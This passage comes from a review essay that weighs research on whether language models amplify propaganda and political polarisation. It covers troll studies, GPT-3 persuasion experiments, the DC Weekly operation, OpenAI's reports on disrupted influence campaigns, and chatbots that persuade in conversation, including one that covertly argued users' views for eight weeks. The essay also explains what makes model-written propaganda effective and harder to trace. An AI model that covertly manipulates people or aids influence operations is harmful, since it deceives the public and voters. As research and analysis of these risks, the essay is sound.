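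2.8 × √(1/44 + 1/1,106) = 0.43

which is a fairly large effect for a few tweets. Bail and colleagues also looked at a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, when 213 people had contact with the trolls. That comparison could detect an effect about half as large and still found none, but it covered only how liberal or conservative people called themselves, not how they felt about the other party.

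In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and checked which of the agency's posts had appeared in their feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in users' positions on eight issues, their votes, or how far apart they thought Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were. They could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of the 18 measures of opinion and perceived distance.

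The study measured polarisation as the perceived distance between the candidates, so it doesn't show whether the trolls made people dislike each other more. It was also observational and covered only Twitter posts, so it doesn't rule out effects from the agency's Facebook pages or from Russian hacking.

The data on who saw the agency's posts give reason to doubt that writing more of them would polarise a country. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and self-described strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, an average user's feed contained about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

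A language model could have multiplied the agency's output, but 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the posts that reached people's feeds. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary people whom the users followed. A thousand new accounts with fluent posts and no followers would therefore have added little.

### Hostile posts in the feed

Hostile posts may still do harm, despite the null results for the Russian trolls. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested such posts on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer before the 2024 election. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence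 and opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four counted as hostile.

After three days with their usual feeds, some participants saw more hostile posts for a week and others saw fewer, while comparison groups' feeds stayed the same. The extra posts, about 11 a day on average, matched each participant's own politics. People who saw more hostile posts felt 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party than their comparison group, and those who saw fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer. Piccardi and colleagues equated each change with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they were scrolling, but the survey after the experiment detected no change in either.

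This is the best evidence for the mechanism that Kreps and McCain described, since messages from people's own side made them dislike the other side more. Bail and colleagues might have missed such an effect because it is small. The margins of error in the X experiment imply a standard deviation of about 13.5 degrees, so a change of 2.48 degrees is about 0.18 standard deviations. That is less than half of the smallest effect that a comparison with 44 people could reliably detect.

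But the language model only chose among posts from participants' feeds, and about a tenth of what people saw before the experiment was already hostile by this definition. An operator who wants to increase hostility can promote existing posts, which requires influence over what people see more than a supply of new text.

The same figures give an idea of how large a direct test of model-written propaganda would have to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ degrees between two groups, researchers need about

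n = 2 × 2.8² × (13.5 / δ)²

people in each. For a difference of 2.5 degrees between hostile posts and none, that is about 460. But if GPT-3's posts made people just one degree colder than a troll's did, it would take about 2,900 people per group to detect the difference. Showing that a model adds to polarisation is much harder than showing that hostile messages cause it.

### Chatbots from the other party

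Most of the recent experiments with model-written text have tried to reduce hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with a chatbot that answered as a typical member of the opposing party. In one of their five studies, 500 people discussed environmental policy with it for ten minutes. Afterwards they understood the other party's views more accurately and felt warmer towards that party.

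In another study, Democrats who had talked with a Republican bot rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 degrees on average, compared with 17 for Democrats who had talked with a bot about cats and dogs or played a video game. So the effect came from what the bot said about Republicans, not just from a pleasant chat.

Kim and colleagues had 1,983 participants each discuss a political issue with a bot that claimed to belong to either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. Dislike fell most when a bot from the other party agreed. It also fell when a bot from their own party disagreed, mainly because people came to like their own side less. Participants' opinions on the issue hardly changed, which confirms that dislike can change without persuasion.

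| | Change in warmth towards the other party | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| More hostile posts for a week (Piccardi and colleagues) | −2.5 degrees | Not measured |
| Fewer hostile posts for a week (Piccardi and colleagues) | +2.1 degrees | Not measured |
| Ten-minute chat with a bot from the other party (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | +4.3 degrees | Mostly gone after a week, in a separate study |
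| Short chat with a bot from the other party that agreed (Kim and colleagues) | +4.3 degrees, compared with a bot from their own party that agreed | No significant difference after at least a month |

Because the effect faded, claims based on a single survey may not hold over time, whether the messages calm people or anger them. A propagandist could keep posting, but none of these experiments measured the effect of months of repetition.

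*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared people who argued a political case with an AI partner with people who did a similar task without one. Overall, the AI partner did not further narrow the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. There was weak evidence that it helped when people argued for what they already believed, and none that it helped when they had to argue against it.

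These bots were civil, and participants knew that they were talking to AI. A troll would hide its identity and purpose, and would want to confirm the worst stereotypes. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that their bots expressed more extreme views than the real voters they represented, although the bots had not been told to exaggerate. The Republican bot still made Democrats' beliefs about Republicans more accurate, because Democrats had imagined Republicans as even more extreme. A bot designed to be worse than people expect might have the opposite effect, but none of these studies tested one.

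Of the bots Kim and colleagues tested, the one that shared a participant's party and opinion was closest to a troll that tells people what they want to hear. But they used it as the baseline for their other results, so their comparisons don't show whether it made people more hostile than no conversation would have.

Some evidence from ordinary use suggests that political disagreement can grow while hostility falls. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative, but the comments also became less toxic and hostile. Partisanship increased mainly among less active users, whose writing showed more signs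 of help from a model. Comments that a model had probably helped to write tended to echo the post they answered.

Language models could push groups apart on issues this way without a troll farm or any intent to deceive. However, Wang and colleagues had to infer from the writing which comments a model had helped with, and they measured partisanship by comparing the wording with speeches in Congress. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's more partisan phrasing hasn't necessarily become more partisan, and a politer comment doesn't show that its readers dislike the other party any less.

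## GPT-3 propaganda: a persuasion experiment and a real campaign

During the early debate, nobody had tested whether GPT-3's text changed readers' minds as much as propaganda written by people. Zellers and colleagues had compared Grover's articles with real propaganda, but only on how trustworthy they looked, and the Georgetown survey on China had no human-written messages for comparison. Nor had anyone studied a campaign before and after it adopted a language model. Researchers published a persuasion comparison in 2024 and a before-and-after study of a Russia-linked website in 2025.

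### Six articles from real campaigns

Goldstein and colleagues began with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. The articles were 151 to 308 words long. One claimed that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each topic. Its prompt contained one or two sentences stating the original article's main point, taken from that article, and three propaganda articles on unrelated topics as models of style and length. The researchers discarded drafts only for being too short or too long, so GPT-3's average includes its failures, unlike the results for GPT-2's hand-picked news stories.

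In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults, following a plan they had registered in advance. Each respondent rated the main claims of four of six topics without reading anything about them, then read an article on each of the other two and rated those claims.

| What respondents read on the topic | Agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
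| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three from the edited prompt on each topic | 52.7% |

The original propaganda raised agreement by 23 points and GPT-3's by 19, about 83% as much. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the intended claim, and they caused most of the shortfall. When the researchers removed them, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-3's effect as 21.2 points, the figure without those two articles.

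The original propaganda contained typing and grammatical errors, so the researchers also tested whether a fluent English speaker could get better results by editing the prompt. They replaced the excerpt in the prompt with a clear statement of the claim and corrected the three example articles. With these changes, GPT-3's articles were within a point of being as persuasive as the original propaganda.

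Only the last row of the table puts GPT-3 ahead, and it needs some discounting. The researchers identified the best article on each topic from the respondents' own answers, so some winners may just have had more agreeable readers. The survey used 42 articles, made up of the six originals and 18 from each version of the prompt. If its 16,442 readings were evenly distributed, each article had about 390 readers, and the standard error of its agreement figure was

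√(0.464 × 0.536 / 390) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. Picking the highest of three equally good articles would then add about 0.85 × 2.5 = 2.1 points by luck alone. That is up to a third of the 6.3-point gain from selection, and the rest still leaves GPT-3 about three points ahead. But each original was a single article, with no second or third version to choose from.

### Believing a claim and changing an opinion

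These effects are surprisingly large, given that GPT-2's news stories had not changed anyone's views on immigration. The most likely explanation is that Goldstein and colleagues asked about claims of fact, and most Americans had probably never considered whether Saudi Arabia would help pay for the wall. Someone who reads that Saudi Arabia promised to help may believe it without changing their opinion of the wall.

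Opinions on policy are harder to change. Stanford's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports experiments in which machine-written messages on subjects such as a smoking ban and a carbon tax moved support by about two to four points on a 100-point scale. Messages written by lay people did about as well. Goldstein and colleagues used a different scale, counting how many people agreed, but the contrast is still a reason not to read their 19 points as a shift in political views.

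The design may also have favoured GPT-3, because its prompt contained the claim that respondents later rated. The researchers acknowledged this and also compared the articles on other measures. Readers found GPT-3's text at least as trustworthy and well written as the original propaganda, though only 38.7% thought the originals trustworthy.

The result from the unedited prompt is the most relevant to a propagandist with poor English. GPT-3 worked from flawed examples and produced articles that readers thought were at least as well written as the originals, though slightly less persuasive. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-3 could do a propaganda writer's job. Nobody timed either method, so we can't tell whether GPT-3 did the job more cheaply. Respondents gave their opinions right after reading, so the survey also can't show how long the new beliefs lasted.

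### True and false tweets

A tool that makes false claims more believable may do the same for true ones. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) tested both kinds of claim in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, using tweets on 11 subjects, including climate change, vaccine safety and the flat Earth. They collected true and false tweets from Twitter and had GPT-3 write others. In an online quiz advertised on Facebook, 697 people judged whether the tweets were accurate.

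| | Tweets by people | Tweets by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| False tweets that respondents recognised as false | 92% | 89% |
| True tweets that respondents recognised as true | 72% | 84% |

GPT-3's false tweets fooled people 11% of the time, compared with 8% for false tweets written by humans. People also believed GPT-3's true tweets more often than human ones, by a margin four times as large. Respondents took an average of 21 seconds to judge GPT-3's true tweets and 29 seconds to judge human ones, and Spitale and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's text was easier to understand.

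Selection may account for some of the difference. GPT-3 produced disinformation in only 80 of 102 attempts, and the researchers left the failures out of the quiz. GPT-3 also wrote each tweet to explain a specific point, whereas Twitter users were writing for their own followers, often in the middle of an argument. A comparison with tweets by a health agency's press office would have been a harder test of whether GPT-3 informs people better than humans do.

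People taking the quiz were told to look for disinformation, which someone scrolling through a feed may not be doing. The quiz also didn't measure persuasion, because someone who marked a tweet about vaccines as accurate may already have believed its claim.

### DC Weekly

In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, revealed that DC Weekly, which looked like an American news site, belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its journalists did not exist. The site published invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, so that others would repeat them as news. One claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of the US Congress repeated the claim.

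Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories mainly from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with the site's own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other outlets had published the same day, many of them from Fox News.

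The operators evidently didn't read everything before posting it. One article from the first day included a statement that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". Others included notes on the instructions, such as to favour Republicans or be cynical about NATO. These leaks are strong evidence that the site used an OpenAI model, but weaker evidence that the model was GPT-3. By then OpenAI also offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and language models often generate incorrect statements about their own version.

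After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared this rate with the busier part of the earlier period and excluded a two-month lull just before the switch. Including the lull would have made the increase look larger.

GPT-3 more plausibly helped by widening the site's choice of material than by doing the work of extra writers. The site had not needed writers before because it copied articles, which takes less effort than having a model rewrite them. With GPT-3, the operators could take a story from a mainstream outlet and have the model add the slant they wanted, or use Russian-language state media in translation. Some leaked text also included a score for the source story's importance, so the operators were probably using the model to help choose what to publish. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else in the operation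 changed at the same time.

They also reported that the site's topics became almost twice as diverse. Their software sorted the vocabulary of the articles into 28 topics and estimated how much of each article belonged to each one. They then calculated the entropy of every article,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

where p₁ is the share of the article on the first topic, and so on. An article on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads over more topics. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%. With natural logarithms, that is equivalent to going from about 1.3 equally weighted topics per article to about 1.6.

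This kind of average measures how mixed the individual articles are, not how wide a range the site covers. A site that published 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence that DC Weekly broadened its coverage. Its articles also covered guns and crime much more in October than in June, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel, but this could reflect what Fox News was covering.

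To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 Americans using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers' ratings of the site's credibility differed by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. The reported P-value of 0.513 implies a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so a change in credibility of more than about five points is unlikely.

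The GPT-3 articles thus compared well with text that people had written for partisan outlets. But the two sets also came from different sources and made different claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

DC Weekly is still the best evidence that a real propaganda operation found such a model useful. After DC Weekly was exposed, the operation used AI again to set up similar sites posing as news outlets in other American cities. But this is a single case, and the study did not measure how many people read the articles or whether anyone voted or acted differently because of them. Wack and colleagues think that most of the rewritten news was there to make the site look genuine. The yacht story did far more for the operation than any of this filler, and the study can't show whether the story would have spread less on a site with fewer articles.

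### From articles to conversations

GPT-3's propaganda was fixed text, so it could not respond to a reader's objections. Newer models can argue back, which makes them more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

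The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence. It moved views by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open model more persuasive by using a second model to choose its replies. They trained the second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's mind most. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching one version of GPT-4o. But the second model was also a version of GPT-4o, so an operator who copied this set-up would still depend on OpenAI.

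Models have also become more persuasive than some human-made campaign material. In an experiment reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a chatbot raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between human persuasion and an older model, Claude 3.5. Some of the chatbot's advantage over the video may come from having more time, since the video lasted a minute at most and the chatbot typically wrote over 600 words.

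In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in format by having people and models argue in the same kind of text chat. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, and the debaters had weeks to prepare.

| Persuader | Average change in views, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
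| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The models' advantage came from speed. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Volume therefore matters within a single conversation, not only in how many posts an operation can produce.

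These experiments also measured behaviour, which the GPT-3 studies did not. After a chat about Save the Children, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and an AI model by 21 pence. In two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely, on average, to sign a real petition. But the models and prompts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Surveying readers' agreement, as the GPT-3 propaganda experiment did, is therefore a poor way to estimate how many would act.

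Most of the effect on attitudes also wears off. Five to ten months after the experiment that pitted AI against debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

All these participants were paid to take part, but a campaign has to find its own audience. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful, but far smaller than one would expect given that the text costs almost nothing to generate.

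The closest test of covert persuasion by a newer model is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It shifted opinion by about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. The covert version had to wait for users to raise the subject, and an operator of fake accounts faces a similar problem, since strangers can ignore a post or stop replying.

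## The objection that people and older bots could already do this

Russia's Internet Research Agency published millions of posts without a language model, and the fake comments of 2017 came from software far cruder than GPT-2. Sceptics concluded that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave propagandists little that they needed. In steps, the argument is:

1. Text does harm only if someone posts it and other people see it, believe it and act on it.
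2. Propagandists could already get enough text cheaply, from people or from simple programs.
3. What they lack is accounts that look genuine, a way of reaching people, and those people's attention.
4. GPT-2 and GPT-3 supplied none of these.
5. The models therefore added little harm.

The conclusion follows only if the premises hold for everyone who might use a model. Much of the dispute is about whether they do, because a student working alone doesn't lack the same things as an agency with 400 writers.

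### Cheap writers or scarce readers

Some sceptics doubted that machine-written text was cheaper than human writing. In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, agreeing not to reveal who said what. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, a summary of the meeting, one participant thought the risk of disinformation was probably modest. This participant argued that photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and had already made people wary, and that human labour might still be more cost-effective. Others expected a model to cost much less than training and paying people. The participants agreed that somebody should study the costs.

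Musser's later estimates support the people who expected savings, at least for short posts. A simpler calculation in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* also suggests savings.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, made a version of the objection that cheaper text doesn't answer. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they responded to the leak of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant to share only with researchers. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies is not what limits influence operations, in which case even free text would change little.

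They also pointed out that GPT-J, which was only slightly less capable, had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use apart from a research study. They thought such use was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because plenty of less sinister misuse had come to light. For example, machine-written stories had swamped a science-fiction magazine, and a university had sent out a machine-written condolence message after a shooting.

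That comparison is weak because an editor who receives hundreds of bad stories will complain, while a propagandist's readers may never learn that anything was wrong. By then, OpenAI had also reported stopping hundreds of GPT-3 abusers, though it had not published the individual cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use a few months after the leak. That September, DC Weekly began rewriting news with an OpenAI model. So propagandists did want such models, but DC Weekly had already been copying articles for free, so it had never been short of text.

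In their comparison with spam, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a theory that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If that were true, better writing would not help scammers. Jenna Burrell, drawing on years of fieldwork, objected that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. Narayanan and Kapoor then added a note calling her objection a compelling reason not to rely on the theory for scams from Nigeria.

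Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that limited attention is the main obstacle to influencing voters with misinformation. During elections, voters already receive more messages than they can take in. People who read misinformation mostly seek it out, so producing more has an effect only if they couldn't find enough before. Reaching people isn't enough either. One campaign showed 1.7 million American voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months and barely affected them.

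Simon and Altay accept that machine-written text could matter more on subjects where little else is available. Even there, they see no clear reason why it would do better than text written by people.

### Who was short of text

How much cheaper text helps depends on what else an operation has to pay for. Suppose it spends a share s of its budget on writing and the rest on accounts, advertising and other ways of reaching people, and that it needs the two in fixed proportion. If a model cuts the cost of writing by a fraction c, the same budget pays for

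1 / (1 − sc)

times as much activity.

| Share of budget spent on writing | Extra activity if text becomes two-thirds cheaper | Extra activity if text becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 35% | 30% | 54% |
| 90% | 150% | 900% |

Musser's model predicts the two-thirds saving when most drafts are usable. The middle row is roughly the upper estimate for the Russian operation's spending on writers. Even free text would have let the operation do only about 50% more, which is a real gain but not a transformative one. The sceptics are close to right about an operator in the top row.

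The objection is wrong about someone in the bottom row, such as the owner of a popular page who has nobody to write for it. But not every small group belongs in that row. A few activists with no followers lack readers as well as writers, and a language model helps them only with the writing.

An operator can have the money to hire writers and still struggle to find ones fluent in the target language. Investigators have recognised fake accounts by a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick where a local would have typed an apostrophe. A model that writes fluently removes those clues and lets operators target countries whose languages they can't write.

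OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes operators who appeared to be in China and asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, to translate and expand articles that were already public. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the resulting Spanish articles criticising the United States, often on the day ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI had not seen a Chinese operation place articles in mainstream Latin American outlets before.

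The same case also supports the sceptics. One article was labelled "sponsored", and the operators had ChatGPT translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. So although ChatGPT produced the Spanish text, the operators probably paid to reach readers. A hired translator could also have done the writing, though more slowly.

### Actors, behaviour and content

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* gives the most careful account of how language models might change influence operations. It draws on an October 2021 workshop of 30 specialists, and some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. The paper sorts the possible changes by whether they affect who runs an operation, how they run it or what they publish.

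Lower costs might attract more people to propaganda and give an advantage to firms that sell it as a service. Such firms are hard for an AI company to screen out because many look like ordinary marketing agencies and have legitimate uses for a model. Operators might run bigger campaigns, test messages on one platform before spreading them to others, and hold conversations with individual targets. Their text might read more like a local's and be harder for investigators to trace.

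DiResta, Musser and their co-authors were highly confident that models would be useful for influence operations, but less confident about how. They also accepted much of the sceptics' case, noting that a campaign is limited partly by how many accounts it can obtain and whether it can get its messages in front of the right people.

Their point about tracing rests on what happened to older bots. Between 2014 and 2016, political operatives often used networks of automated accounts to push a hashtag or an opinion. The accounts tended to repeat the same words, which made them easy to find, and Twitter changed its formula for trending topics to reduce their influence. Some well-funded state propagandists then moved to fewer, more carefully developed personas run by people.

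A model that gives every account its own wording could make the large networks workable again. This answers the claim that older bots could already do the job, since those bots worked only until someone searched for the repeated text. It doesn't answer the claim about accounts, because a platform can still check when and from where a thousand accounts post, and users can still choose not to follow them.

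### Harm without winning attention

An operation can also do harm without persuading anyone. To bury an awkward story, it only needs to distract people. Even an operation that gets caught can make people suspicious of honest sources. Both aims depend more on volume than on quality, so text that is easy to mass-produce suits them.

Simon and Altay doubt that a flood of machine-written text would confuse many voters, since most people get their news from a few sources they trust. That is reasonable for news, but officials lack this protection because their job includes reading messages from strangers.

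Kreps and the political scientist Doug Kriner tested this by sending 7,132 American state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. According to the summary in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often than the students' on some topics and about as often on others.

Legislators are expected to deal with letters from the public, so the senders didn't have to compete for attention. The students did at least as well as GPT-3, so people could already write letters as effective as the model's. But at five minutes each, it would take people 1,250 hours to write 15,000 different letters. The amount of text matters a good deal when officials have to read what strangers send them, as they also do with public comments.

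Even sceptics treat conversation as the most serious exception to this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that personalised conversation, rather than cheaper messages, was probably the biggest threat from language models in both disinformation and fraud. People who write back are already paying attention, but a template bot can't answer their unexpected questions, and a person can keep up only a few conversations at once.

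In a February 2025 report, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that seemed to belong to a Cambodian operation running a "pig butchering" scam, in which fraudsters court people online before taking their money. The operators used ChatGPT to translate and write comments for social media and messaging apps. People ran such scams long before ChatGPT, but a model lets them court victims whose language they don't speak.

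This reply is much stronger for newer models than for those of 2019 and 2020. GPT-2 was unreliable even over a few paragraphs, and GPT-3 could take only a short exchange into account. The bot thegentlemetre got sincere responses on Reddit, but it answered questions and did not build relationships with anyone.

People now also start political conversations with chatbots on their own initiative. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their vote.

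In the experiments that followed, people who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent as people who used a search engine. Telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user's opinions made no detectable difference. The results are reassuring about people who use a chatbot to check facts, but less informative about fake accounts, which approach people who haven't asked for anything and don't know they are talking to a machine.

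### The elections of 2024

The 2024 elections tested the objection against better models than GPT-3, and the sceptics did well. Simon and Altay collected counts from several countries:

| Place | What researchers or companies counted | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| United Kingdom | viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | the same, for both elections combined | 11 cases |
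| Bangladesh | items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9%, counting deepfakes only |
| United States | election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | fact-checked misinformation during elections | less than 1% |

Most misleading material took familiar forms, such as real pictures with false captions, so propagandists evidently didn't need AI to make something that would spread.

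These counts are a poor measure of machine-written text, though. Fake audio and images are often recognizable, and fact-checkers want to know whether they are fake. When a written post makes a false claim, fact-checkers check the claim and have little reason to ask whether a person or a model wrote it, so any machine-written posts were probably counted as ordinary misinformation. The figures show that deepfakes were rarer than many people had feared, but not how much of the other misinformation came from a language model.

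American intelligence agencies, which have access to more information than academics, said in September 2024 that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. Their assessment also covered text.

Simon and Altay concluded that the evidence ruled out strong, measurable effects on elections, but not subtle ones. They argued that if AI had swayed many voters, the effect should have shown up somewhere, such as in a gap between polls and results. That is a good argument against a landslide caused by AI, but comparing polls with results wouldn't reveal a shift of half a percentage point, which is well within the usual error of a poll.

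A quiet year is also limited evidence about later ones. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agreed that generative AI had not caused the widespread damage in 2024 that some people feared, but warned against mistaking this for stability.

### Operations that OpenAI has found

OpenAI's threat reports, which began in 2024, describe individual operations in more detail, and several of these operations fit the objection closely. The operators who placed the Spanish articles also had ChatGPT write comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. Accounts posing as Indians and Americans posted the comments on X, where they drew little engagement. An operation aimed at Ghana's presidential election used the models largely to write comments on its own posts, so that it would seem to have the audience it evidently lacked.

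In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two more groups of accounts that were probably Chinese. One produced comments and images claiming that new data centres were raising families' electricity bills, a subject Americans were already arguing about.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a self-styled expert community, supposedly based in Israel, that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. Although the operators had ChatGPT, they filled the community's website with academic work that they had copied and credited to the wrong people. The AI-written posts promoting the community seem to have reached fairly small audiences, and they led OpenAI to the rest of the operation. Using a company's model can thus make an operation easier to find, a risk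 that hiring writers doesn't carry.

The most successful operation in these reports relied heavily on people. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts behind a fake research centre that worked to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a scale that runs to 6, the first it had disrupted at that level.

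The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it for the campaign's content. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The Internet Research Agency had used the same method in 2020, when it hired real journalists to write for PeaceData.

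The campaign used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents, as well as for office work. But local staff gave the centre credibility that a model couldn't have supplied.

An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time is better evidence against the objection. It used ChatGPT and placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. Ten years earlier, CounterPunch had published a handful of articles by Alice Donovan, also an invented journalist, before plagiarism gave her away. The two cases differ in too many ways to credit the model with the whole increase, but this is the kind of work DiResta expected GPT-3 to make easier.

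### What the counts leave out

These cases are all operations that somebody caught. By early 2023, Meta and Twitter had removed well over a hundred influence operations, and *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* cautions that the true number was probably higher, because operators try to stay hidden.

The undetected operations are unlikely to resemble the known ones. Suppose ten skilled and ten clumsy operations are running, and investigators find 10% of the skilled ones and 90% of the clumsy ones. They will publish ten cases, nine of them clumsy. Readers of their reports will think most propagandists are incompetent, when half are skilled. These numbers are invented, but some bias of this kind is almost certain, and it favours the sceptics.

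Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI can read what its customers ask for, but often can't tell where the text ends up. A social media platform can see the posts and the accounts, but usually not which model wrote the posts. If an operator runs an open model on their own computers, no AI company sees the requests.

One example of the problem is in the February 2025 report, where a group, probably in China, used ChatGPT to fix code for a tool meant to monitor protests in the West. The tool seemed to run on a Meta model that anyone could download, and OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used the tool.

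Evidence of success can make an operation look more effective than it was. The Russians behind the Latin American research centre were using ChatGPT to tell a superior how well they were doing, and people in that position have reason to exaggerate. DiResta, Musser and their co-authors note that intelligence agencies have long overstated the effects of their influence operations to gain standing within their own governments.

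### Accounts that run themselves

GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced only text. Newer models can also act as agents, operating software over many steps with little supervision. If an agent could open accounts, give each one a believable history and talk to strangers for months, it would supply some of what the sceptics say is scarce. Adkins and Hibbard imagined something close to this in 2019 with their "machine personas".

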